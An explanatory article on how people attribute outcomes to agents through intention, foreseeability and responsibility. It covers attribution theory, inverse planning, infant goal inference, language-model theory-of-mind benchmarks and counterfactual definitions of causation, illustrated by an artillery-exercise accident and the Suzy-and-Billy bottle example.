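# How people attribute outcomes to agents through intention and responsibility, and whether AI systems can represent these notions

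## Cause, agent, intention and responsibility: the basic notions

In psychology, attribution is the process of tracing an event to its causes. When people helped cause the event, observers consider not only the physical causes but also what those people wanted, what they knew and how far to hold them responsible. Social psychologists have studied such judgments since the middle of the twentieth century, and philosophers for far longer. Computer scientists now test whether AI systems, mainly those that generate text, make these judgments the way people do.

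A single accident is enough to show that these notions differ. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives it as an example of the stories used to test AI systems. A general on an artillery exercise wants one of two abandoned buildings, A or B, shelled, and lets a platoon leader choose which. The platoon leader passes the order on to a soldier. The general does not know that workers are cleaning inside A. The platoon leader and the soldier both know, but the platoon leader still orders the strike on A, and it injures the workers.

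### One accident, several questions

A shell bursting inside an occupied building caused the injuries, and this is a good explanation even though it mentions no people. It is an example of token causation (philosophers also say actual causation), in which one particular event causes another, as opposed to a general law such as "smoking causes cancer". People often check for token causation with a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had something been different. For example, had the platoon leader picked B, the workers would have gone home unhurt. Many events pass this check. The workers would also have gone home unhurt if the cleaning firm had sent them a day later, yet few people would say the firm's schedule caused the accident. Naming one of the many events an outcome depended on as "the" cause is called causal selection, and it seems to rely on norms. A norm may be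 statistical, a standard of what usually happens (abandoned buildings usually stand empty), or prescriptive, a standard of what ought to happen (nobody should fire on an occupied building).

Asking who caused the injuries is different, because the answer has to be an agent, something whose behaviour people explain by what it wants and believes. The general, the platoon leader and the soldier are agents, but the shell isn't. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. The story makes this much easier for readers by stating who knew what. Someone watching through binoculars wouldn't have that help and would have to work backwards from the actions, asking which goals and beliefs would make it sensible to shell A when B was empty. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning.

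People can intend an action or its outcome. An action-intention is meaning to perform an act, as the platoon leader meant to order a strike on A. An outcome-intention is meaning to bring about the result, and nothing in the story shows that he wanted anyone hurt. Philosophers make the same point by describing one act in several ways. In an example from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and thereby alerts a burglar he knows nothing about. On Davidson's view, the man has done one thing, which is intentional under the first two descriptions and unintentional under the third. Yu and colleagues use "intention" only for the action, but note that some classic theories of blame use it for the outcome. Anyone comparing two experiments on intention therefore has to check which of the two each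 one measured.

Foreseeability is a separate notion. It is the extent to which an agent knew or should have known that the outcome would follow. The platoon leader could foresee the injuries without desiring them. The general did not know, though a court of inquiry might well ask whether he should have checked.

"Responsibility" is used in two senses. Causal responsibility is the degree to which observers credit an outcome to one agent's contribution, before any moral verdict. Yu and colleagues use the word for the extent to which an agent is accountable, a judgment that already counts coercion and ignorance in the agent's favour. Besides intention and foreknowledge, they single out voluntariness (was the agent free of orders and pressure?), controllability (did the agent have the practical means to prevent the outcome?) and obligation (did the agent have a duty to prevent it?). One of these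 factors can be present without another. The soldier's orders constrain his choice, but that alone doesn't determine whether he could have spoken up or held his fire. The general may owe the workers a duty of care even though he never knew they were there.

Blame is moral criticism of an agent for an outcome or act, and the agent can answer it with a justification or an excuse. "I had no idea anyone was inside" is an excuse. If the exercise had been a real battle and enemy guns had been firing from A, the platoon leader could have offered a justification. Responsibility in the accountable sense is necessary for blame but does not guarantee it, and psychologists have built step-by-step models of how people get from holding someone responsible to blaming them. Most of their evidence comes from vignettes, short stories written for an experiment, in which one or two factors vary. For example,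 changing one sentence of the artillery story so that the general has heard about the workers should change readers' verdicts on him while everything else stays the same.

### Personal and impersonal causality

The modern psychology of attribution starts with Fritz Heider. In his 1958 book *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations*, he worked out, largely without experiments, what ordinary people mean by words such as "can", "want", "intend" and "ought". His central contrast is between personal and impersonal causality. Personal causality covers "instances in which p causes x intentionally", a line Malle and Ickes (2000) quote from the book in *Fritz Heider*. Everything else is impersonal, including effects that a person causes without intending them. Heider's example, reproduced in Psychology Fanatic's *The Art of Interpretation*, is a stick that strikes someone. It matters to the victim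 whether the stick fell from a rotting tree or an enemy threw it.

Heider's mark of personal causality was equifinality, meaning that the end stays fixed while the means vary. If a person steps to the left, a falling branch will miss them, but an enemy will adjust his aim. With impersonal causes, different conditions lead to different effects, whereas an agent who wants a result will reach it by another route when the first is blocked.

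The same test separates the two intentions in the artillery story. Suppose the workers had been cleaning B instead. If the platoon leader would then have ordered the strike on B, he intended to hit the workers. If he would still have shelled A because it was nearer, he intended to hit a near target, and he foresaw and accepted the injuries. The test provides useful evidence of intention but is a poor definition of it. Some acts happen only once and leave no variation to observe, and a thermostat holds a room at twenty degrees in all kinds of weather, although most people think it doesn't want anything.

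Heider's successors largely lost the contrast. According to Malle and Ickes, they read "personal versus impersonal" as "caused by something in the person versus something in the situation", which is a different distinction. Someone who grows sad at the thought of a dead brother is sad because of something inside them, but nobody would say they grew sad on purpose. Once researchers had sorted all behaviour, intended or not, by whether its cause lay in the person or the situation, they had no further use for the concept of intention.

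### Kelley's three kinds of information, and what they miss

The most influential theory from this reading was the covariation model, which the American psychologist Harold Kelley proposed in 1967. Kelley described people as informal statisticians who attribute an effect to whichever possible cause is present when the effect is present and absent when the effect is absent. They use three kinds of information: consensus (whether other people behave the same way towards the same thing), distinctiveness (whether this person behaves this way only towards this thing) and consistency (whether this person behaves this way towards it on other occasions).

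Suppose investigators want to know why the platoon leader fired on building A while people were inside, and the exercise has been run many times with different officers and targets, as the model requires.

| Consensus | Distinctiveness | Consistency | Where people put the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: other officers choose B | Low: he endangers bystanders at other targets too | High: he chooses A every time | The person: he is reckless |
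| High: other officers also choose A | High: he spares occupied buildings elsewhere | High: he chooses A every time | The target: A may be the only building in clear view |
| Low: other officers choose B | High: he spares occupied buildings elsewhere | Low: on other days he chooses B | The circumstances of that day |

*The How and What of Why* (McArthur, 1972) was an early test of the model. Participants read sixteen responses supposedly made by other people, covering emotions, accomplishments, opinions and actions, and said what had caused each one. Each response came with information indicating high or low consensus, distinctiveness and consistency. A control group read the responses without this information. Psychologists have argued ever since about whether people give consensus as much weight as they should.

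A more basic difficulty is that most accidents happen once, so people have no record of what this officer did on other mornings. Orvis, Cunningham and Kelley (1975), in *A closer examination of causal inference*, assumed that people already expect one of the three patterns when they consider a case, so a little information may be enough to suggest the rest. Kelley also proposed that people hold general assumptions about how causes combine, for instance that either of two causes would have been sufficient alone. Both ideas make the model more realistic, but it still leaves out intention.

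Bertram Malle, the psychologist who co-wrote the essay on Heider, objects mainly to that omission. People explain unintentional behaviour by mere causes and intentional behaviour by reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires on which the agent chose to act. If the platoon leader misread his map and called in the wrong coordinates, the explanation will be tiredness or bad light. If he picked A knowingly, the explanation will be that he wanted the exercise over with and thought A the quicker target. A worthwhile inquiry would have to distinguish an officer who misreads maps every week from one who cuts corners every week. Both would produce the same row in the table above, with low consensus, low distinctiveness and high consistency, so Kelley's model attributes both accidents to "the person".

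In *Attributions as behavior explanations*, Malle thinks the ambiguity of the word "attribution" helped to hide the problem. It can mean inferring a trait from someone's behaviour or explaining that behaviour. Calling the platoon leader reckless attributes a trait to him but leaves open what he was trying to achieve. Knobe and Malle found the distinction useful for an old question in the field, whether people explain their own behaviour by the situation and other people's by the person. They argue that this is too simple, and that distinguishing reasons from causes such as stable traits reveals several separate differences between how actors and observers explain behaviour.

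### Reasons as causes, and agents as causes

Davidson argued in 1963 that reasons are causes, which many philosophers in the 1950s had denied. On his account, a reason for acting is a desire for some end together with a belief that the act will serve it. The platoon leader might have two reasons for his order. He wants a quick finish and thinks A will provide one, and he also has a grudge against one of the cleaners. Either reason would make sense of the order, but he may have acted on only one, and the moral verdict depends on which. *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004) quotes Davidson as writing that a person can have a reason and perform the act, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". Davidson saw no way to explain what it is to act because of a reason except to say that the reason caused the act. If so, Malle's distinction between reasons and mere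 causes is a distinction between two sorts of cause, those that work by giving the agent a point in acting and those that don't.

The argument challenges opponents to produce a better account, and some philosophers have tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which the agent's goals explain the act. The platoon leader acted from the grudge if he would have chosen A even if it saved no time, and this fact about his purposes does not depend on a causal link. Davidson also raised a problem for his own position. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement they gave him reason to make, yet he did not let go intentionally. The reasons have to cause the act in the right way, and philosophers have not yet agreed on what that way is.

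A more radical rival theory treats the agent as the cause. Roderick Chisholm, another American philosopher, argued in his lecture *Human Freedom and the Self* (1964) that if a man's beliefs and desires caused his deed, he could no more have done otherwise than a weak dam could have withstood a flood. An act that nothing caused would be nobody's doing either. Chisholm concluded that the agent himself, not an earlier event, causes at least one event in every responsible act, presumably something in the brain. Critics ask how an agent's causing a brain event differs from the event just happening. Chisholm fairly answered that causation between events is equally hard to explain, but this does not make his own notion any clearer. He added that people may get the idea of a cause from experiencing their own power to act. If that is right, something that had never acted would have trouble understanding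 causes.

### What the question means for a machine

A language model is a program that predicts text. In pretraining, engineers have it predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of writing, and after each round they adjust its internal settings to make the correct continuation more likely. They usually then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, selected set of material so that it follows instructions and gives answers people prefer. The pretraining text includes novels, court reports and online arguments, which are full of judgments about who was in the wrong, and the people who rate the model's answers bring their own judgments. The model's output probably reflects some of these judgments.

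The model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every word. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning, so researchers have to look for one. They often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one property from hidden states. To test whether a model represents foreknowledge, for example, researchers run it on many stories in which they already know whether the agent foresaw the harm, train the probe on the hidden states, and then try it on new stories. If the probe does clearly better than guessing, the hidden states contain the information, though the model may not use it. Researchers can check whether it does with an activation intervention, in which they shift the hidden state towards "he knew" while the model runs and see whether its answer about blame changes.

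Whether AI systems can represent intention and responsibility is therefore more than one question, and each calls for different evidence. One is whether a system gives the same verdicts as people, which can be tested by showing both the same vignettes and comparing their answers. Another is whether the system represents the notions internally, meaning that its hidden states distinguish the officer who knew from the general who didn't, and that its verdict depends on this difference. Matching verdicts can't settle the second question, because a system might only have learned that people in stories who give orders tend to get the blame. Yu and colleagues therefore measure agreement, readability and the effect of interventions separately, and they do not assume that a model that agrees with people reasons as they do.

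The remaining question is whether the system is itself an agent to which these notions apply. A program could judge the general, the platoon leader and the soldier exactly as a good court would without wanting anything itself. If the same program chose the target, people would start to ask about it, as they do about the platoon leader, whether it knew about the workers, whether it would have picked B if they had been in B, and whether there is any point in blaming it.

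## Inferring goals and beliefs from behaviour

People infer goals and beliefs from behaviour so readily that they do it even when watching cardboard shapes move. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed this fourteen years before Heider published his book on personal and impersonal causality.

### Two triangles and a disc

Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944) describes a film, about two and a half minutes long, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle, part of which opens like a door. Heider and Simmel asked 34 students to write down what happened. One described moving geometric shapes. The other 33 saw living things, mostly people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as people, and their accounts agreed closely. All but one called the large triangle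 aggressive, a bully or something similar, and 33 thought the disc went into the "house" for safety while the triangles fought. Half of this group thought the film showed two men fighting over a woman.

Heider and Simmel then looked for what in the film produced these readings. Viewers identified agents partly by which shapes could move by themselves. When the door opens, it moves together with a triangle, and nothing in that moment shows which is pushing the other. Viewers always said the triangle moved the door, because elsewhere in the film the triangles and the disc move on their own and the door never does. Viewers used timing to tell which shape hit the other. They saw the shape that moved first and stopped on contact as the one hitting, so running the film backwards turned the large triangle from attacker into victim.

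Viewers need more context to infer motives. The disc enters the house during a fight, and most viewers who explained this said it was hiding. The large triangle makes much the same movement soon afterwards, and viewers said it was going after the disc, which it then does. A third group saw the film backwards and had far less context for inferring motives. Nearly all of them still saw people, but one described a prisoner escaping from his executioner and another described a couple arguing over their child.

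### Infants expect the short way round

Newborns a few days old prefer to look at shapes that start moving on their own or change speed, according to the review *When shapes are more than shapes*. Infants who recognise something as an agent must still work out what it wants, and the best-known work on how they do this comes from the psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra.

In one experiment, infants repeatedly watched an animated ball jump over a barrier to reach a second ball, until they lost interest. Then the barrier disappeared, and the ball either jumped as before or went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had already seen it many times. Developmental psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the infants had apparently expected the ball to take the shortest available route to the second ball, even if that meant moving in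 a new way. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* puts this ability at nine months or earlier.

Gergely and Csibra called this the teleological stance. It links a goal, an action and the surroundings, so an infant who knows two of these can infer the third. Infants seem to give more weight to whether a movement is efficient than to whether it is anatomically possible. In a later study, infants of six to eight months looked longer at a hand that needlessly moved objects out of the way than at an arm that snaked around an obstacle in an anatomically impossible way. If a movement is wasteful from the start, infants may not see a goal in it.

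Psychologists disagree about where the expectation comes from. Some trace it to infants' own experience of moving, others to visible cues such as self-started movement and equifinality, which Heider considered a mark of personal causality. *The Relation Between Goal‐Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation* allows for both. *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants* reports that even four-month-olds react to irrational actions, but only when the scene contains a barrier. It leaves open whether this sensitivity is innate or learned.

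### Running a planner backwards

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the teleological stance into a calculation. For each possible goal, the observer asks how likely it would have made the actions that the agent took. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

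The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the agent moved. Calculating the middle term requires a theory of how agents choose, and Baker and colleagues assumed that they usually, but not always, pick the best option. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is minus the total cost of reaching the goal through that action. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the best option. The agent acts at random when β is zero and almost always takes the best route when β is high.

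Suppose someone stands in a corridor with door A three steps to the left and door B three steps to the right. Each step costs 1, and an observer thinks the two doors equally likely as goals. If the person wants A, stepping left begins a trip that costs 3 in all, so its value is -3. Stepping right costs 1 and leaves four steps to go, so its value is -5. With β at 1, a person who wants A will step left with probability

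e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.88

and a person who wants B will do so with probability 0.12. The person steps left. The equal priors cancel, and the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.88. A second step left is just as strong a piece of evidence, because the two options still differ in value by 2, and it gives

0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²) ≈ 0.98

The result also depends a good deal on the other assumptions. If β were only 0.1, the first step would raise the probability of A to at most 0.55. If the observer had initially given A a probability of 0.1, B would still be slightly more probable than A after the first step.

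To compare this with human judgment, Baker and colleagues showed sixteen people films of a small circle moving through mazes with three marked goals. They described the circle as an intelligent alien, stopped each film at various points and asked how likely each goal was. In some mazes a solid wall stood in the way, and in others the wall had a gap. An alien that walked around a solid wall might have been heading for either goal A or goal B. When it walked around a wall with a gap, people rated B much less likely, because an alien that wanted B would have gone through the gap.

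The model fitted best when it allowed the alien to change goals. Its predictions then correlated 0.97 with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.82 for a version with one fixed goal. But a crude rule that the goal is whatever the agent last moved towards scored 0.96. When a second group saw longer stretches of the path and judged what the alien had wanted earlier on, the three scores, in the same order, were 0.95, 0.57 and 0.91. Most of the fit therefore doesn't require any planning. The case for inverse planning depends on the few trials in which the latest move suited A and B equally. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B if the alien had earlier ignored the gap, and a rule based only on the last move can't reproduce that.

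### When the agent is wrong about the world

The aliens in the maze could see everything. The general in the artillery story couldn't, and an observer who leaves this out will misread him. The remedy is to infer goals and beliefs together:

P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief) × P(belief | what the agent could see) × P(goal)

Letting the platoon leader choose A makes equal sense for a careful general who believes the building is empty and a callous one who knows it isn't. The observer can't tell them apart by the order alone, so must use the other two terms, what the general could have seen and what sort of man he is. A court of inquiry would look for evidence on the same two points.

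*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) models this joint inference, and *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extends the model to what the agent perceives. In their scenes, a character looks for lunch where food trucks can park in two places. He sees a Korean truck in the first place but walks on to check the second. From this one detour, an observer infers that he would rather eat something else and that he thinks it might be there.

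Infants may be able to infer goals and beliefs from behaviour in a simple form. *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* includes a study in which rabbit characters open boxes, one of which holds a toy they want. When the rabbits knew that the toy had moved, infants preferred to look at the rabbit that opened the new box. When the rabbits wrongly believed the toy was still in the old box, infants preferred the rabbit that opened the old box. The preferences were mild, at 58 and 57 per cent of looking time.

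### Where inverse planning breaks down

The choice rule treats every departure from the best route as random noise, but human mistakes are seldom random. If a man drives to his old office every Monday out of habit, the model will infer that he wants to be there. Lowering β makes such errors more probable under the model, but it also weakens the evidence from every other action. Baker and colleagues' fixed-goal version could explain a detour only as noise, which is partly why it did badly.

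A second difficulty is that many goals can fit the same behaviour. Baker and colleagues gave their participants three goals to choose from, but someone observing the platoon leader has no such list. The leader would shell A if he wanted a quick finish, held a grudge or wished to impress a superior. It is even harder to infer from his order whether he intended the injuries or only accepted them.

*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies goal inference in richer scenes. In its animations, which follow the style of the 1944 film, two agents push objects, help each other or get in each other's way, and there are 36 possible goals. The paper's model, SIMPLE, estimates the agents' goals, relationship and strength, simulates how such agents would move under the laws of physics, compares the result with the video and revises the estimates. Its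 estimates of goals correlated 0.82 with people's judgments. A version without the physics did much worse, since an observer can't tell whether an agent is trying to move something without some idea of the agent's strength.

SIMPLE had the most trouble when two agents pulled one object towards different corners. It identified the right goal 59 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for people, and often mistook an agent that wanted the object for one that only wanted to stop the other. It is also slow, because each revised guess needs many simulations. Ying and colleagues doubt that people do this when they understand a scene at a glance. People may use quick rules for easy cases and run rough simulations only when those rules fail. If so, inverse planning is a better description of what people are trying to infer than of how they infer it.

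### The dispute over false beliefs

Psychologists usually test theory of mind in children with a false-belief task. In one version, Maxi puts his chocolate in the blue cupboard and leaves, and while he is away, someone moves it to the green one. The psychologist then asks the child where Maxi will look for it. To answer "blue", the child has to distinguish what Maxi believes from what is true. Because the task is a story followed by a question, it was an obvious test for language models.

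Michal Kosinski did so in a study he circulated in 2023 and published in 2024. As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, he had a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write forty new tasks, so that no model could have memorised the answers. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski argued that the ability had emerged from learning to predict text.

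Tomer Ullman replied in 2023 by making small changes to such stories. In one classic version, someone finds a bag that is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate", and so expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that anyone could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, often still answered as if the label had fooled the person. This is good evidence that GPT-3.5 had learned the usual pattern of the story, but weaker evidence about GPT-4.

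In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues widened the comparison by giving people and models a broad set of theory-of-mind tests. Trott and colleagues then examined 41 freely downloadable models in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026). According to the summary in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), larger models were more sensitive to what a character knew, but the statistics of language did not fully account for the same effect in people. By October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reported that leading models match people on many of these tests but still make errors when the format changes slightly. Models now commonly passed false-belief tests, and researchers had begun to ask what models could do with the beliefs they inferred.

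### Knowing what Mary knows, and using it

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories, written with the help of language models and all approved by three human checkers. In one, Mary picks up a tin of Pringles that contains mouldy crisps and walks to the supermarket till. Each story comes with three questions, in this case whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the tin or report it, and, if she pays, whether that is reasonable. Every question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

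| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Gu and colleagues later added GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to their comparison. It almost always answered correctly that Mary didn't know, but it still misjudged her conduct more than half the time. Scores far below 50 per cent can't come from guessing. They suggest that the models judged Mary by what the reader knows. A model that does this would also condemn the general for injuries he didn't know he was risking.

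Asking models to think step by step helped only a little. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her go by. GPT-4o reasoned at some length that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control, but didn't address how the neighbour could know about the snake. Showing a model its own answer to the first question worked better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the third question rose from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent, but GPT-4o's reached only 42.2. So at least some models could supply the relevant fact but didn't use it unprompted.

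More recent models show the same gap with pictures. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine vision-language models, which take images as well as text, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each scene showed three blocks on a table and a "director" on the far side, with a screen hiding one block from him. When asked which blocks the director could see, the models were right 71 per cent of the time. When the director asked for the largest block, they had to choose the largest one he could see, and were right only 12 per cent of the time. Seven of the nine models never chose correctly, while Gemini 3.0 Pro was right in all twelve scenes. The models that Zhang and colleagues retested without the screen made almost no mistakes, so they could see the blocks and follow the instruction.

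Adults make this mistake too. In earlier studies, people's accuracy on the two questions differed by about 44 percentage points, compared with 59 for the models. Several models improved when Zhang and colleagues had them state, just before choosing, what the director could see. GPT-5.5 went from zero correct answers out of twelve to ten, but GPT-5.4 stayed at zero.

Results are different in competitive games. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play the role of an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that adapted to what the player expected it to do. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it adjusted to opponents that reasoned at both shallow and deep levels, and it did better than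 people.

Older models scored far lower than people in the inspection game until Sohail and colleagues asked them to predict the employer's choice before making their own. GPT-4.1 then matched people's scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved, from 14.2 points to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than chance. A higher score in such a game therefore doesn't prove that a model is better at predicting its opponent.

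### Showing machines the triangles

Heider and Simmel's method has an advantage over stories as a test of machines, because a film of plain shapes contains no faces and no words such as "thinks" or "wants" for a system to rely on. Ying and colleagues showed their animations to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model of 2025. Its judgments correlated less than 0.6 with people's, well below SIMPLE's. A smaller network trained on these animations tended to mistake a tug-of-war for cooperation, presumably because two agents that hold the same object move together whether they are carrying it or fighting over it.

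Zhang and colleagues gave their nine models a set of clips that psychologists have used for decades. In some, one triangle coaxes, mocks or tricks another. In others, one triangle chases or follows another, or both drift about. The models described each clip in their own words, and three other language models scored how much intention the descriptions contained, from 0 to 5. In an earlier study with human scorers, ordinary adults' descriptions of the coaxing, mocking and tricking clips averaged 4.3. The nine models averaged 2.3 on these clips, and all scored below the adult average. Their scores were closer to people's on the chasing, following and drifting clips.

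The models were at a disadvantage because they saw each clip as sixteen stills in a grid. When the stills were unnumbered, none of the nine models attributed the most intention to the coaxing and tricking, less to the chases and the least to the drifting. Five models produced this order when the stills were numbered, so part of the difficulty lies in following a sequence of pictures. But Zhang and colleagues also reversed the order of the stills for four of the models, and this barely changed the average scores. In 1944, the same reversal had led people to see a prisoner escaping his executioner instead of a bully chasing a couple. Developers have since replaced most of the nine models with stronger ones, so these scores describe the systems of mid-2026 and may understate what the newest can do.

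## Testing whether an act made a difference

An observer who has worked out what the platoon leader wanted must also judge whether his act brought it about. If the leader ordered the strike on A hoping to hurt the workers, but a gas leak hurt them a minute before the shells landed, he got the outcome he wanted without causing it. The simplest way to judge whether his act made a difference is to imagine what would have happened without it.

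### Two ways to defeat the but-for test

Lawyers call this the but-for test, under which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. In the original story, the platoon leader's order passes this test. Suppose, though, that a second platoon had orders to shell A a minute later. The workers would have been hurt whatever the platoon leader did, so by the but-for test his order did not cause their injuries, but hardly anyone would accept that as a defence.

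Philosophers usually illustrate the problem with Suzy and Billy, who both throw stones accurately at a bottle. Suzy's stone gets there first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's stone would have shattered it a moment later. This is preemption, in which one cause acts before a backup can. Everyone agrees that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, but the bottle would have broken even if only one of them had thrown, so neither throw passes the test.

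In overdetermination, both stones hit at the same instant and either would have been enough to break the bottle, so neither is a backup. Again, neither throw passes the but-for test, although most people would say that both throwers broke the bottle. A better test has to identify a cause in both cases and still distinguish between them.

### Suzy and Billy in equations

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed such a test in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, made it simpler and stricter. To apply it, one first turns the story into variables that are 1 if something happens and 0 if it doesn't. ST and BT stand for Suzy's throw and Billy's throw, SH and BH for each stone hitting the intact bottle, and BS for the bottle shattering. Structural equations then describe what depends on what:

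- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH

Each equation works in one direction only. To imagine that Suzy doesn't throw, one sets ST to 0 and recalculates everything that depends on it.

An event, or a combination of events, is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if they keep the values they actually had and the event is changed, the outcome does not happen.
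3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

The last condition prevents "he dropped a lit cigarette and sneezed" from counting as the cause of a fire. The middle condition is the main test of whether an event made a difference. When the set is empty, this condition is the same as the but-for test, so any single event that passes the but-for test still counts as a cause. The table shows what else the middle condition can do.

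| Situation | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw, BH kept at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Billy doesn't throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If Suzy doesn't throw, Billy's stone hits and the bottle shatters anyway. But Billy's stone did not actually hit the bottle, so condition 2 permits keeping BH at 0. With BH fixed, removing Suzy's throw leaves the bottle whole, which makes her throw a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause. Without it, the bottle could survive only if Suzy's stone missed, but ST and SH are both actually 1, so the bottle still shatters whichever other variables are kept at their actual values.

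Fixing BH in the third row blocks the backup route through Billy's stone, which shows whether the route through Suzy's stone mattered. The row is not a prediction of what would have happened without Suzy's throw, since Billy's stone would then certainly have hit. Halpern justifies fixing BH on the grounds that people argue the same way. When asked why they blame Suzy, they point out that her stone hit the bottle and Billy's didn't.

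The earlier versions also let variables take values they never had, which led to some strange results. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, but the assassin has already decided not to poison it. Under the earlier versions, the antidote caused the man to survive, because it would have saved him if the coffee had been poisoned. Under the 2015 version, the antidote is at most part of a cause, together with the assassin's decision.

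Halpern treats overdetermination in the same way. If both stones hit at once, the two throws together are a cause, and each throw is only part of that cause. He remarks that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in his sense. This is reasonable, but it means the definition no longer matches everyday speech exactly.

The verdicts also depend on which variables one includes. Without SH and BH, the model reduces to BS = ST or BT, and Suzy and Billy become indistinguishable. Whoever writes the equations must already know that it matters whose stone hit. The test also gives wrong answers in some cases, however carefully one applies it. Suppose the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the man dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of his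 survival. Yet without the bodyguard, the man would never have been in danger. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded from other problem cases that equations alone aren't enough to determine what caused what, and he added assumptions about what normally happens.

### Causation as a push

Process theories are a rival view that doesn't rely on imagined alternatives. They hold that one event causes another if a continuous physical process connects them and transfers something such as force or momentum. The survey *Causation* gives billiard balls as the standard example, in which the cue ball moves the eight ball by passing on some of its momentum. Process theories also handle the stone-throwers easily. They count Suzy's throw as the cause because her stone transfers force to the bottle, while Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was.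 If both stones hit together, both throws are causes because both stones transfer force.

The psychologist Phillip Wolff turned this idea into a theory of how people choose causal words. In one of his scenes, fans beside a pool blow on a small boat. If the boat is heading elsewhere and the wind pushes it into a cone, people say the fans caused it to hit the cone. If the boat is already heading for the cone and the wind comes from behind, they say the fans enabled it to reach it.

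Process theories have most trouble with omissions. If a neighbour fails to water someone's plants and the plants die, no force passes from the neighbour to the plants, yet people readily say the neighbour caused their death. Wolff and his colleagues later introduced "virtual forces" to handle omissions. These are forces that would have acted if things had been different, so using them comes close to conceding that the theory needs counterfactuals. The limitation matters a great deal for judgments about people, who often do harm by giving an order or neglecting a duty.

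*A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* (Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues, 2021) reviews mixed experimental evidence on whether people judge causes by mechanism or by whether the act made a difference. In 1982, Thomas Shultz found that adults and children from different cultures relied mainly on whether there was a plausible mechanism. In 2009, Chang tested the two views against each other with a toy train that knocked down a house of cards. A person either pushed the train or opened a gate to let an already moving train through. In some versions, a second train would have knocked the cards down anyway. People gave the person more causal credit when the cards would otherwise have stayed up. Whether the person had pushed the train or opened the gate did not affect how much credit they gave.

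### Billiard balls, a brick and a teleport

Gerstenberg and his colleagues think that people do track physical processes, but use them to simulate what would have happened otherwise. They call their theory the counterfactual simulation model. In its simplest form, the strength of a causal judgment is

P(e′ ≠ e | S, remove(C))

Here C is the candidate cause, S is everything that happened, e is the actual outcome and e′ is the outcome of a simulation without C. The formula is the but-for test with a probability instead of a yes or no. The simulation runs on a physics engine, the kind of program that moves objects in video games. It includes small random changes to the balls' directions because people can't extrapolate a path exactly.

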